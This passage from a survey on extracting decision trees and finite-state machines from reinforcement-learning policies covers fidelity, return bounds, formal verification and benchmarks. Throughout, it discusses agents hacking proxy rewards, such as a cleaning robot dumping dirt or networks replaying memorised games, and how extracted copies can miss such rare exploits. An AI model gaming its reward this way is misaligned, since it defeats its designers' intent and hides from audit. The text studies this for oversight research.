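Step 1 reduces the number of feature pairs in step 2. The submarine game Seaquest has 172 features, which form 14,706 pairs. Removing the constant features leaves 54, which form 1,431 pairs. Without step 1, the researchers' computer ran out of memory on some games.

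INTERPRETER restricts the oblique tests to plain differences between two features, which are easy to interpret. For example, the difference between two heights is a vertical distance, and the difference between an object's current and previous positions is how far it has moved. A test that summed ten features with different coefficients might fit the network better, but few people could say what it meant.

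Converting the tree to Python involves no learning, so any error in the program was already in the tree. For instance, if a necessary quantity is missing from the features, the tree cannot test it. Kohler and colleagues give the example of the oxygen level in Seaquest.

The paper includes a Pong program that fits on a third of a page and scores 15.5. Most of its tests compare the heights of the ball and the player's own paddle, or check how far away the ball is. But one branch chooses a direction based on the height of the opponent's paddle. A reader might notice this and ask whether the network relies on the opponent's paddle, which would be a shortcut. The branch could also be an accident of the extraction, because the opponent follows the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation of 99.9 percent. A tree-learning program choosing between two nearly identical features may take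 either.

An extracted program can agree with its teacher in every state and still not show the rule the teacher follows. In another example from Kohler and colleagues, the teacher was a human expert's policy for fertilising maize in a simulator. They describe it as a schedule that applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The extracted program chose the same action as the expert in every state, but none of its tests uses the number of days alone. The tests compare the amount of nitrogen with the number of days, the weight of the grain, the stage of growth and the biomass of the plants.

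Kohler and colleagues count this as a success and report that an agronomist found the important features sensible. But if the expert follows only the calendar, the program misrepresents what the policy depends on. Biomass increases as the days pass, so a test on one can replace a test on the other. In a drought, when plants grow slowly, the expert would still fertilise on schedule, but the program might not.

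### Trees trained without a teacher

All of these difficulties come from having two policies, one that acts and one that people read. Some researchers avoid them by training a tree directly with reinforcement learning, so that the policy people read is the one that acts.

Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the policy's numbers in the direction that raises the return. Decision trees are hard to train this way because switching a test to a different feature is not a small change. Silva, Killian and colleagues solved this with differentiable trees. Each test computes a weighted sum of all features and turns it into a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7. The tree then takes 70 percent of its output from one branch and 30 percent from the other. Gradient descent can train such a tree, but the result is hardly more readable than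 a neural network.

After training, the differentiable tree is converted into an ordinary one. Each test keeps only the feature with the largest weight, and each leaf keeps only its most likely action. A test with weights of 0.6 for height and 0.5 for speed would therefore ignore speed after conversion. The conversion barely changed the average score on cart-pole, from 500 to 499.5, but on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently, the average fell from 97.9 to −88. If the differentiable tree still controls the agent while people read the converted one, it is again uncertain whether the rules they read match the agent's behavior.

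*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to train a neural network that is exactly equivalent to a decision tree. Instead of the state itself, the network receives a range for each state variable. It can narrow these ranges by running tests, each of which slightly reduces its reward. In Pong, with all heights scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the range for the ball's height would start at 0 to 1. If the network tests whether the height is at most 0.5, and it is, the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.5. The network can run more tests until it chooses a move in the game, and then the ranges reset.

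To extract the tree, one gives the network the widest ranges and checks its output. If the output is a test, that test is the top of the tree, and one repeats the process with the ranges that follow from each of its two outcomes. Every branch eventually ends in a move. The tree describes the network's behaviour without error because the ranges are the network's only input. During training, a second network receives the full state, but it only helps estimate returns and does not choose actions.

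Topin and colleagues compared directly trained trees with VIPER's trees on a road with three lanes. The first lane gives 10 percent less reward per unit of distance but has no potholes, and each pothole in the other two lanes subtracts 5 points. An agent that has the pothole positions should weave between the lanes. A very shallow tree can't store all the positions, so it should stay in the first lane, and the directly trained trees did so. VIPER's shallow trees were trained to copy a teacher that weaved, but they changed lanes at the wrong times and earned less reward.

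VIPER's tree drives badly, but it is the more useful description of the weaving teacher because it at least shows that the teacher changes lanes.

The method also makes learning harder, since the network has to learn which tests to make as well as how to act. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that this limits the method to very simple tasks. Their method, SYMPOL, uses an ordinary tree throughout training. When the tree acts, every test has a definite answer and uses a single feature. SYMPOL treats the tests as smooth only when computing how to improve the tree, which gives an approximate direction for gradient descent.

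SYMPOL's trees average about 50 nodes. Training them is less stable than training a neural network, because a change to the top test can send most states down a different path. To reduce this instability, SYMPOL collects more experience between updates as training goes on. It also uses a neural network to estimate returns, but only during training.

A directly trained tree can hack its reward as easily as a network can. A tree trained on the looping robot's reward might well learn to empty the bin onto a clean floor. The emptying rule would have to be in the tree, because the tree alone would control the robot. An extracted tree might lack that rule even if the original network had learned the behavior.

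### Policies with memory

A tree that tests only the current state cannot describe a policy with memory. Suppose a robot behaves well for its first 100 steps and then begins to cheat. If the step count is not among the tree's features, the tree outputs the same action for a given state before and after step 100, so it cannot reproduce both behaviors.

Recurrent networks have this kind of memory, stored as a list of numbers that they update at every step. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) turned such networks into finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a limited number of states. Each state has its own action, and the next observation determines which state comes next. Here "state" means the contents of the memory, not the situation in the game.

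First, they train a small network to compress the memory into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The units in this layer can only take the values −1, 0 and 1, so a layer of four units has 81 possible settings. They do the same for the observations. Then they insert both layers into the original network and, if its performance drops, train it further to match its old behaviour. Finally, they run the network and record each memory setting that occurs, the action that follows it, and the observations that lead from one setting to the next. A standard algorithm merges equivalent settings.

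Some of the resulting machines were tiny, including one that played perfect Pong with three memory states and ten kinds of observation. Koul and colleagues also concluded that some of their Atari networks made no real use of memory and others made no real use of the screen. The Bowling machine, for example, carried out a fixed series of actions whatever it observed.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, re-examined the machines before merging any states. They looked for decision points, which are memory states where the next step depends on the observation. At each one, they deleted all branches but one and checked whether the score fell. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point this way and keep the full score. A Space Invaders machine with 102 decision points scored 1,820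 with or without them. In Pong, a fixed list of button presses won by 21 points.

This worked because the games were deterministic. The same button presses always led to the same screens, so an agent could repeat one successful game forever. The designers of a Pong agent presumably want it to hit balls it has not seen before. By that standard, a network that had only memorised a winning game would be exploiting a fault in its environment, but an observer would see only perfect play.

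The finding does not quite prove that the networks ignored the screen. Most of the machines had decision points, so their networks reacted to something, even if the reactions made no difference to the score. The machines also contain only transitions that occurred in recorded games, so they don't show what a network would do if somebody moved the ball.

In Pong, merging states had hidden all this, because the small merged machine looked like a policy that reacts to the screen and needs no memory. Danesh and colleagues extracted a machine from one Pong network that had 383 memory states and no decision points, so it follows a fixed script. Merging reduced it to three memory states, all of which are decision points.

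The two versions play the same game and get the same score. If each screen always appears at the same step, a policy can choose its next move either by counting steps or by looking at the screen, and the recorded games are consistent with both. The merging algorithm favours the description with fewer states. Here the shorter description was more misleading because it made a memorised game look like skilled play.

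On cart-pole, a machine with four memory states had two decision points left after branches were deleted, and it still earned the full score of 500. This machine does depend on what it observes, and it is small enough to study. Lunar Lander was harder to simplify. One machine had 1,426 memory states before pruning and 1,387 after, 184 of them decision points.

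## Mathematical results: what agreement with the network guarantees

Theorems show that high fidelity or high return guarantees less than one might hope. A copy can earn nearly all of its teacher's return while behaving differently from it.

### VIPER's return bound

VIPER favours training states in which the teacher's worst action would lose a lot of return. Bastani and colleagues based this on an identity that holds for any copy. Let the copy run, and consider each action a that it takes in a state s. The teacher would earn V(s) from that point if it took over at once, and Q(s, a) if it took over just after the copy's action. The difference is the price of that action, and the prices add up exactly to the return that the copy gives up:

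J(teacher) − J(copy) = expected total of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the copy's episode

J is the expected return, as before. A disagreement is free if the teacher could still earn just as much afterwards.

Their main theorem turns this into a guarantee. After enough rounds of training, at least one of the copies very probably satisfies

J(copy) ≥ J(teacher) − Tε − c

where T is the number of steps in an episode and c is a remainder that hardly depends on T. The quantity ε is a weighted error rate. It is the average, over the states that the copies visited, of each disagreement with the teacher multiplied by VIPER's weight for that state, for whichever available policy makes this average smallest. In a 200-step episode, an ε of 0.05 would mean a loss of at most 10 points plus the remainder.

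The equivalent bound for DAgger, which treats all disagreements alike, multiplies the plain error rate by T and by the largest loss a single mistake can cause. If T is 200 and one mistake can lose all 200 points in an episode, an error rate of 1 percent allows a loss of 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400 points, so the bound guarantees nothing because the loss it allows is more than the episode's total.

The theorem does not cover decision trees. It requires a convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) measure of error, so that training can reliably find the lowest point, and the error measure for trees isn't convex. Bastani and colleagues therefore describe the tree version as a heuristic.

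The theorem also guarantees little if the tree is too small to imitate the teacher, because ε is then large. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which an agent crosses a 12-by-12 grid of slippery ice with holes. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, VIPER's trees with up to eight leaves averaged 0.19. Trees of the same size that Vos and Verwer optimised directly for return averaged 0.68. VIPER used some of its leaves on a part of the grid that the teacher often visited but the tree never reached. Those leaves don't help the tree cross the ice, though they are still useful to someone who wants to know what the teacher does there.

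### A corridor with two prizes

Bastani and colleagues also constructed a task in which higher fidelity comes with lower return. In a version with specific numbers, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with 99 squares on each side of it, and has 300 steps. There is a trapdoor one square before the left end, and going down it earns 300 points. The left end is worth nothing, and the right end is worth 299.5. The episode ends when the agent goes down the trapdoor or leaves by either end.

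The teacher walks left and takes the trapdoor. It has enough time to reach it even from the far right, so it would turn back from any square except the last one on that side.

Now compare two very simple copies:

- "Always go left" agrees with the teacher on 99 of its 100 moves. Its one mistake is to walk past the trapdoor, and it earns nothing.
- "Always go right" agrees with the teacher on 1 of its 100 moves, the last, and earns 299.5.

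The identity shows why. The first 98 moves to the right lose nothing, because the teacher could still turn around and collect the 300 points. The next move, onto the last square, loses half a point, and walking past the trapdoor loses all 300.

VIPER's weights are cruder than these losses because they assume the copy takes the worst action, not the one it actually takes. In this corridor, trying an unavailable move ends the episode, so the worst action loses 300 points on every square where the choice of action matters. All those squares get the same weight, so the weights don't single out the trapdoor.

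So neither fidelity nor return guarantees the other. Neither measures whether a policy does what the designers intended, because fidelity involves no reward at all and J, V and Q all come from the proxy reward. Suppose the trapdoor is a bug, and the designers wanted the agent to reach the right end. The teacher is then hacking its reward, while "always go right" does what the designers wanted and earns 99.8 percent as much reward. A person who took that figure as a sign of a good copy would read one harmless rule and wrongly conclude that the teacher isn't hacking its reward.

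### Rare exploits

Suppose a teacher uses an exploit in 0.1 percent of the states it visits. A tree that misses the exploit but matches the teacher in every other state has 99.9 percent fidelity, which most people would consider excellent.

The training data may miss the exploit by chance. A random state misses it with probability 0.999, so 3,000 independent states all miss it with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Even when the data include the exploit, they typically contain only about three examples of it, and a tree of limited size gains very little accuracy by adding a leaf for them.

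States from the same episode are not independent, which can make the exploit much easier to miss. If the exploit fills one episode in every 1,000, it still accounts for 0.1 percent of states. But if the 3,000 sampled states come from ten episodes of 300 steps, the chance of missing it is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99 percent. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take about 3,000 episodes, or 900,000 states.

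A theorem in *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) gives the number of samples needed to copy a model into a simpler class. It measures the copy's error as the probability that the copy and the original differ on a random input, which is one minus fidelity. If the simpler class can match the original perfectly, roughly log(1/δ)/ε samples are enough to get the error down to ε, with a probability δ of failure. For an error of 0.001 and a 5 percent chance of failure, this is about 3,000 samples, ignoring a constant factor. A tree that omits the exploit has an error of exactly 0.001, so it still satisfies the guarantee. Excluding that tree would require setting ε below the frequency of the exploit, which nobody knows in advance. If no simple model can match the original perfectly, the required number of samples can be much larger, and in some settings no finite number is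 enough.

VIPER's weights help if a lot of return is at stake in the states with the exploit, but only if VIPER has collected such states.

As the vase example suggested, VIPER should tend to keep exploits that earn a lot of proxy reward and may leave out harm that the proxy does not measure. This is an inference; Bastani and colleagues did not test it on a policy known to hack its reward. In the extreme case, the harmful states drop out of the training set. For example, a cleaning robot that has collected all the dirt might wait in a corner or in front of the fire exit. If no action affects the dirt count any more, the state has a weight of zero and VIPER never samples it. Even if the teacher blocks the exit every time, the tree's rule for that state will depend on the training data from neighbouring states. The return bound would be unaffected, because this error does not reduce the proxy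 return.

The weight also doesn't measure how much an exploit gains over the honest action. If the exploit earns 50 points, the honest action earns 49 and a third action earns nothing, the state has a weight of 50. VIPER will sample the state often and probably copy the exploit, but only because the third action is so bad.

### Many rewards fit one policy

Rules describe what a policy does, and many different objectives can lead to the same behaviour. We therefore can't conclude from a robot's rules alone that it is trying to keep the floor dirty.

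In the corridor, for example, the teacher's policy is the best one if the trapdoor is worth 300 points and the right end 299.5, if the right end is worth nothing, or if the trapdoor is worth 1 point and the right end is worth -1,000. Someone who knew the teacher's action on every square could not tell these rewards apart.

Rewards can differ in much less obvious ways too. Give every state s a score Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

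new reward = old reward + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The scores of the states in between cancel out, so the total change over an episode is the last state's score minus the first state's. If every final state has a score of zero, all policies that start in the same state gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy stays the best even though the reward for almost every move may have changed. If later rewards are discounted, Φ(s′) must be multiplied by the same discount factor. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) builds on a 1999 proof of this result and works out all the reward changes that leave the best policies the same.

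Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that several rewards typically fit the behaviour even with unlimited data. It defines the ambiguity of a data source by grouping the rewards that would produce the same data. An agent that chooses better actions with higher probability provides more information about its reward than one that always takes the best action, because the frequencies of its choices show how close the actions are in value. An extracted tree usually keeps only the teacher's top action in each state, so it discards this information.

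Designers looking for reward hacking normally wrote the proxy reward themselves, so they don't have to infer it from the rules. They only have to judge whether the behaviour serves their purpose. The ambiguity matters more for shortcuts. In the original CoinRun levels, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end wall have the same best policy, so rules that describe the agent perfectly in those levels are consistent with both objectives. The ambiguity can also be harmless, because all the rewards that fit may lead to the same outcome in a given application, a point made in the 2024 paper.

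### Which questions are easy to answer for a tree

Trees have one clear advantage over networks, which is that a computer can answer many questions about them quickly. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, made this precise for models with on-or-off features and a yes-or-no output. Applied to a cleaning robot that either empties its bin or doesn't, their questions look like this:

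| Question | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Do "floor clean" and "bin not empty" settle this decision, whatever the other features are? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Would changing at most k features change the decision? | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| In how many of the possible inputs with a clean floor does the robot empty its bin? | polynomial time | #P-complete |
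| Is there a set of at most k features that settles this decision? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of the other entries, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than the NP-complete ones.

To answer the first question for a tree, we follow only the branches compatible with a clean floor and a bin that holds dirt, and check whether every leaf they lead to has the action "empty the bin". For VIPER's perfect Pong tree, such a check would involve at most 385 leaves. For a network, the obvious method is to try every combination of the other features, which means more than a billion inputs if there are 30 of them.

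The last question is hard even for trees, which matters for people who read them. The conditions along a path determine the decision, but a path may test ten features when two of them would be enough, and finding those two can be difficult.

These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to analyse. Barceló and colleagues also say that they are not proposing a definition of what people find interpretable. The questions cover all conceivable inputs, including many that never occur. *Hard to Explain* (2024) restricts such questions to inputs that resemble the training data, and networks are still the hardest kind of model to analyse.

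### Functions that need an enormous tree

A question that can be answered in time polynomial in the size of the tree is easy only if the tree is small. Some simple functions don't have a small tree. The standard example is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of features are on and 0 otherwise. Flipping any one feature changes the answer, so a tree has to test every feature on every path. With 32 features, the tree needs 2³² leaves, which is more than four billion. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes a network that computes the parity of N features with 3(N − 1) neurons when N is a power of two. For 32 features, that is 93 neurons.

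Accepting an approximate tree doesn't help much. If the path to a leaf skips even one feature, the leaf is right for exactly half of the inputs that reach it. A tree with a million leaves would therefore agree with the network on about 50.01 percent of inputs at best. *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness* (2024) proves a more general version of this result.

A policy is unlikely to depend on the parity of 32 features, but smaller cases do occur. For example, a staircase light with a switch at each end is on when exactly one switch is up, which is the parity of two features. A decision tree can represent this rule with only three tests, but the usual tree-learning programs can miss it because they choose one test at a time and neither switch is informative by itself. In Vos and Verwer's experiments, VIPER's small trees averaged 0.34 on a task of this type, while the best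 tree of the same size scored a perfect 1.

The right symbolic feature would solve the problem. If the list of features includes "an odd number of switches are up", one test is enough, even with 32 switches. But somebody has to think of that feature before the extraction.

Some networks contain a small tree that it may be possible to extract efficiently. Boix-Adserà proved that efficient extraction is possible when each partial path through the tree, such as "floor clean and bin not empty", equals a weighted sum of the activities of the network's units. The proof for trees of any depth also assumes that all combinations of on-or-off inputs are equally likely. The method uses the network's internal activity as well as its answers. Boix-Adserà does not expect arbitrary networks to have a useful simple version.

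### Proofs about extracted trees

Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to extract a 31-node tree for a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The tree played perfectly in simulation, and they then tried to prove automatically that it could never lose.

The ball and the paddle move in straight lines between bounces, and a tree divides the possible states into regions with one action each. The proof uses these two facts to write the whole game as a set of linear inequalities. Bastani and colleagues wanted to show that a ball that starts in the upper half of the box always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same holds after each return, so the game never ends. They gave the opposite claim to Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula. If Z3 had shown that no such values exist, the proof would have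 been complete.

Verification instead found that when the ball starts near the edge of the box, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues traced the failure to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and fixed it by adding a test at the top of the tree. Lengthening the paddle slightly also worked. In both cases, Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the player never loses.

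The teacher network did not make this mistake, so the flaw came from the extraction, and attributing it to the network would have been wrong. Bastani and colleagues added that they could not rule out the network losing from some other starting position.

Bastani and colleagues also found a gap between the reward and the goal on cart-pole. The network and the tree both earned the maximum score, but neither was stable, meaning that the pole did not settle upright. The reward only required it not to fall too far. They then extracted a new tree from a controller designed to be stable and proved that this tree was stable near the upright position. The first policy was not a serious case of reward hacking, but comparing the tree with a written requirement revealed an instability that the score did not measure.

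For another cart-pole tree, Bastani and colleagues proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps in a simplified model of its motion. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) went further in *VESPA*. Their program starts with a box that contains all possible starting states. The tree's tests divide the box into pieces, and the tree takes a single action within each piece. The program calculates where each piece can end up after one step, encloses the result in a new box and repeats. If no box ever includes a state in which the pole has fallen or the cart has left the track, the tree is safe. If one does, the tree may still be safe, because the boxes are slightly too large.

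König and colleagues trained 21 trees with VIPER and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For 20 of them, they found actual starting states that led to failure. The three trees with the highest returns all passed the ten-step check, so the failures came after step ten. One of these three failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. By the same calculation as for the rare exploit, 1,000 test episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a failure. A 95 percent chance of seeing one would require about 25 million episodes.

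In this task the reward matched the safety requirement completely, since the agent earned points only until it failed. The average return was nearly perfect despite the failures, because a few failures among millions of episodes hardly change an average.

### Whether a proof carries over to the network

Proving that a tree has a property does not guarantee that the network has it too, because the two may differ in the states that matter. For example, the tidy copy's two rules make it easy to prove that the copy never puts dirt on the floor, but the looping robot it copies does so ten times per episode.

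Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to bridge the gap with fidelity for simulated drones that exchange messages while hunting three targets on a grid. They extracted one tree per drone, with about 1,800 tests each and a fidelity of 97.9 percent. Then they used PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a random process, to check 18 requirements for a team of five. The trees met 16 of them, failing one on how often the drones caught all the targets in time and one on how well they divided up their roles. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3 percent, below the limit of 1 percent. To keep the calculation manageable, Farooq and Iqbal considered the drones in pairs and estimated the behaviour of the others from recorded runs, so the results describe an approximate model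 of the trees.

They then derived a bound for the networks. If the tree disagrees with the network in a share ε of states and an episode has H steps, then

risk with the network ≤ risk with the tree + H × ε

With 200 steps and 2.1 percent disagreement, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound is useless here, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To guarantee a collision risk below 1 percent, the trees would need about 99.9965 percent fidelity.

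Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2 percent of them. The trees and the networks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on the three safety requirements compared, and by 4.4 points on catching all the targets. The 10,000 episodes are good evidence that the networks rarely collide, but that evidence doesn't depend on the trees.

Another option is to prove properties of the network directly, as Thrun did in the 1990s, but this remains difficult. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that the problem is NP-hard and that most tools check one decision at a time, not a whole episode. It lists rare failures over long periods as an open problem. Even for single decisions, checking a network can take much longer than checking a tree. Bastani and colleagues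 calculated how much one can change a Pong state before the policy chooses another action. This took under three seconds per state for their 769-node tree. For a network with the same inputs, four states took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes each, and the fifth was still unfinished after an hour.

The standard reply is to deploy the tree instead of the network, so that a proof about the tree applies to the policy controlling the robot. Bastani and colleagues planned to do this from the start. Deploying the tree also makes repairs possible, like the extra test in the toy Pong tree. König and colleagues automated repair by retraining trees from the regions where the proof failed. In a task where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, none of the original trees was provably successful, but their method produced one that was in 53 of 60 runs. Ordinary retraining did so in 46,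 so much of the improvement came from the additional training. On cart-pole, they extended the proven period from an average of 64 steps to at least 93, but the average return fell from 496 to 423.

Deploying the tree is an option only if a tree can perform the task. The running robot's tree nearly matched its network's return, but the parity example shows that some policies have no tree of practical size.

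A proof can reveal that the deployed tree exploits its reward only if someone has written down a requirement that the exploit violates. For example, the looping robot's tree could be checked in seconds against the requirement that "the robot never puts dirt back on the floor". A designer who hadn't thought of that requirement might correctly prove that the robot never falls down the stairs and never runs out of battery, and still miss the exploit.

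The proof also depends on a model of the environment. The agents that surfed on boxes in hide-and-seek relied on a flaw in the simulator's physics. A proof based on ordinary physics would show that box surfing is impossible, even though the simulator allows it.

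## Benchmark measurements of fidelity, return and size

The theorems bound how far a copy can stray from its teacher. Researchers have measured how far copies usually stray, mostly on three groups of tasks. Classic control tasks, such as cart-pole, describe the state with 2 to 24 numbers. Simulated robot tasks, such as half-cheetah, use a similar number, but the policy has to choose continuous forces for several joints at once. Atari games can need hundreds of numbers just to list the positions of the objects on the screen. Extracted trees usually match their teachers on classic control, but the results on robots and Atari vary much more.

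### Return on easy and hard tasks

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves from ten networks. On seven of the ten tasks, the tree's return was about the same as the network's. On Lunar Lander, the tree did much better, scoring 233 points to the network's 149. The tree's return was much lower on the other two tasks, both of which involve robots. It scored 5,023 to the network's 8,898 on half-cheetah, and 1,815 to 3,917 on Walker2d, a two-legged robot.

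These percentages depend on the teacher as well as the copy. VIPER's half-cheetah tree nearly matched its teacher, but that teacher scored only 4,189. Ringer and Tokic's tree reached only 56 percent of its own teacher's return, yet it would have beaten both VIPER's tree and its teacher if the two versions of the task are comparable.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. It covers about 40,000 policies extracted from networks trained on eight classic control tasks, four simulated robots and four Atari games. The extracted policies belong to 15 classes: five sizes of ordinary tree, five of oblique tree, four of small neural network, and a linear policy, which computes its action from weighted sums of the features. The trees had between 4 and 128 nodes.

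To compare tasks, they rescaled every return so that a random policy scores 0 and the teacher scores 1. They then dropped the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averaged the rest. The averages were roughly 0.8 to 0.9 on classic control, no more than about 0.3 on the robot tasks and no more than about 0.2 on Atari. These averages include scores from four-node trees and tiny networks, so they describe a typical copy rather than the best one. The Atari figure is the least certain, because only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games.

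The best copies did much better. Some solved Pong and half-cheetah, meaning they passed a fixed score on each, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180 state variables to Pong's 20. Kohler and colleagues found that no class of policy was best in every environment. A small neural network gave the best balance of return and simplicity on Lunar Lander, and a tree did so on Pong.

The benchmark measured simplicity without human readers. Each policy was written as plain Python, and the benchmark recorded the time to compute an action and the program's size in bytes. Time is a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and size is a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. A large decision tree can do well on time because each decision follows a single path. Size matters more when looking for an exploit, because the exploit could be on any path.

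Atari results were better in an earlier experiment, where the 64-node oblique trees from Kohler and colleagues' INTERPRETER matched or beat their teachers on six of eight games. For Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, 16 nodes were enough. The paper describes the scores on the other two games as comparable, but also reports that no 64-node tree matched the teacher on Tennis. Ordinary trees scored far below the teachers, even with many nodes. The low 2025 averages don't contradict these results, since they cover all 15 classes and different teachers.

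In the robot tasks, INTERPRETER's trees matched their teachers on half-cheetah and swimmer but failed on Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper. One likely reason is that Walker2d and Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so a single bad step can lose all later reward, while half-cheetah and swimmer episodes continue after a mistake.

INTERPRETER matched its half-cheetah teacher with a small tree, while Ringer and Tokic, who say they used its extraction method, fell far short with a large one. The reason for this difference is less clear. Ringer and Tokic mention only an ordinary tree-learning program, so their trees may have lacked INTERPRETER's oblique tests.

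### What pruning removes

Ringer and Tokic then tried to make their trees shorter. Their most successful method runs the tree, counts the visits to each node, and deletes a batch of the least visited ones. It then runs the shortened tree and keeps the deletions if the return has not dropped too far. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately.

A smaller tree is not always a worse controller. On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine control, the original tree had 1,024 leaves and earned 90 percent of the teacher's return. With 116 leaves it earned 52 percent, but with 32 leaves it earned 78 percent. Some of this may be noise, because returns varied widely between episodes.

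This method's deletion order is poorly suited to detecting reward hacking, because the rule for a rare exploit is in a part of the tree that the policy seldom visits and so is among the first candidates for deletion. Like VIPER's weights, the check on return protects the rule only if the exploit earns a noticeable amount of proxy reward. However, the method records every deletion it accepts, so an auditor could read the deleted branches as well as the final tree.

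### A tree that runs a power grid

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) extracts a tree from a neural network that controls a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 power lines. When a line is close to overloading, the agent can redirect electricity by switching equipment between busbars, which are shared connection points inside a substation. The agent has 219 possible actions. The reward favours survival and spare capacity and penalises overloads and blackouts.

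A decision tree with 100 leaves was fitted to the network's choices, using only states in which at least one power line was above 85 percent of its limit. The tree picked the network's first choice in 78.3 percent of test states and one of its top three choices in 99.9 percent. In 100 new episodes, the tree earned an average reward of 5,584 and the network 4,530. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 episodes, and the network did so in 37.

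The 78.3 percent fidelity is less impressive than it looks, because a single leaf covers 89.6 percent of the samples and always outputs the same action, a switch at substation 8. If the same share of test states reaches this leaf, the other 99 leaves handle only 10.4 percent of them. Even if the tree matched the network on all of those, a policy that always made this one switch would agree with the network at least 67.9 percent of the time. The other leaves therefore add at most 10.4 percentage points. Fidelity figures would be much easier to judge if researchers also reported the fidelity of the best single action.

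Dmitruka and Freivalds also shuffled the values of one feature at a time to measure how much each policy depended on it. The network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on which busbar each piece of equipment was connected to. The tree's top test checks the connection of a single element. A person who read the tree to find out what the network relies on would probably get the wrong answer, which is a particular problem for finding shortcuts. However, this kind of measurement is less reliable when features are correlated.

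The average reward also hid one risky episode, in which the tree kept the grid running to the end but briefly pushed a line above 120 percent of its limit.

### Why fidelity and return come apart

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, give two striking examples. They extended SILVER, a 2025 method for tasks with two actions, to Atari games. The method works as follows:

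1. For each recorded state, calculate how much each feature contributed to the network's choice.
2. Group states with similar contributions into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find a state on the border between them.
4. Ask the network for its action in each border state, and fit a tree or a formula to the answers.

Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which form 36 pairs, and Road Runner has 18, which form 153. Each copy therefore learned from only 36 labelled states in Ms. Pac-Man or 153 in Road Runner.

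One of the Road Runner trees agreed with its teacher in 54.7 percent of states but earned more reward. A logistic regression scores each action with a weighted sum of the features and picks the action with the highest score. In Ms. Pac-Man, one such model agreed with its teacher in 82.9 percent of states but performed poorly. The two copies had different teachers and played different games, so they can't be compared directly.

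ReShap, the follow-up method by Qian and colleagues, allows a fairer comparison because it fits the copies to all the recorded states instead of a few on the borders. For one Lunar Lander network, the tree agreed with the teacher in 78.0 percent of states and earned 45.6 percent of its return. A logistic regression agreed in 73.0 percent of states but earned 198.4 percent of the teacher's return. The teacher was one of the weaker agents in the study, and the same difference in return is a larger percentage when the teacher's own return is small.

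As in the corridor with two prizes, the effect of disagreements on return depends on where they happen. Firing the wrong engine may do no harm high above the ground but destroy the lander just before touchdown. If the teacher often makes mistakes, disagreeing with it can even improve return.

Fidelity can also be perfect simply because a network never changes its action. One of ReShap's Ms. Pac-Man networks chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so every copy matched it trivially and the extracted tree had a single leaf. Including this network in an average would make the method look more faithful than it is. The one-leaf tree is still very useful for an audit, because it makes clear that the network didn't react to anything in those games.

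Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That ranking makes sense for a copy that will replace the network, but not for one used to audit it.

### Copies that outscore their teachers

The power-grid tree, the Road Runner tree and Ringer and Tokic's Lunar Lander tree all outperformed the networks they copied. Ringer and Tokic suggest that their network was overfitted and that simplifying it helped. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that their network selected actions partly at random and sometimes selected a poor one, while the tree always selected the same action in a given state.

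Bewley's warning about copies that outperform their teachers applies to all three. The identity behind VIPER's guarantee implies that a copy can earn more than its teacher only if, in some states, it takes an action worth more than the teacher's usual choice. A higher score therefore proves that the two policies differ in a way that affects the return, unless the score is due to luck.

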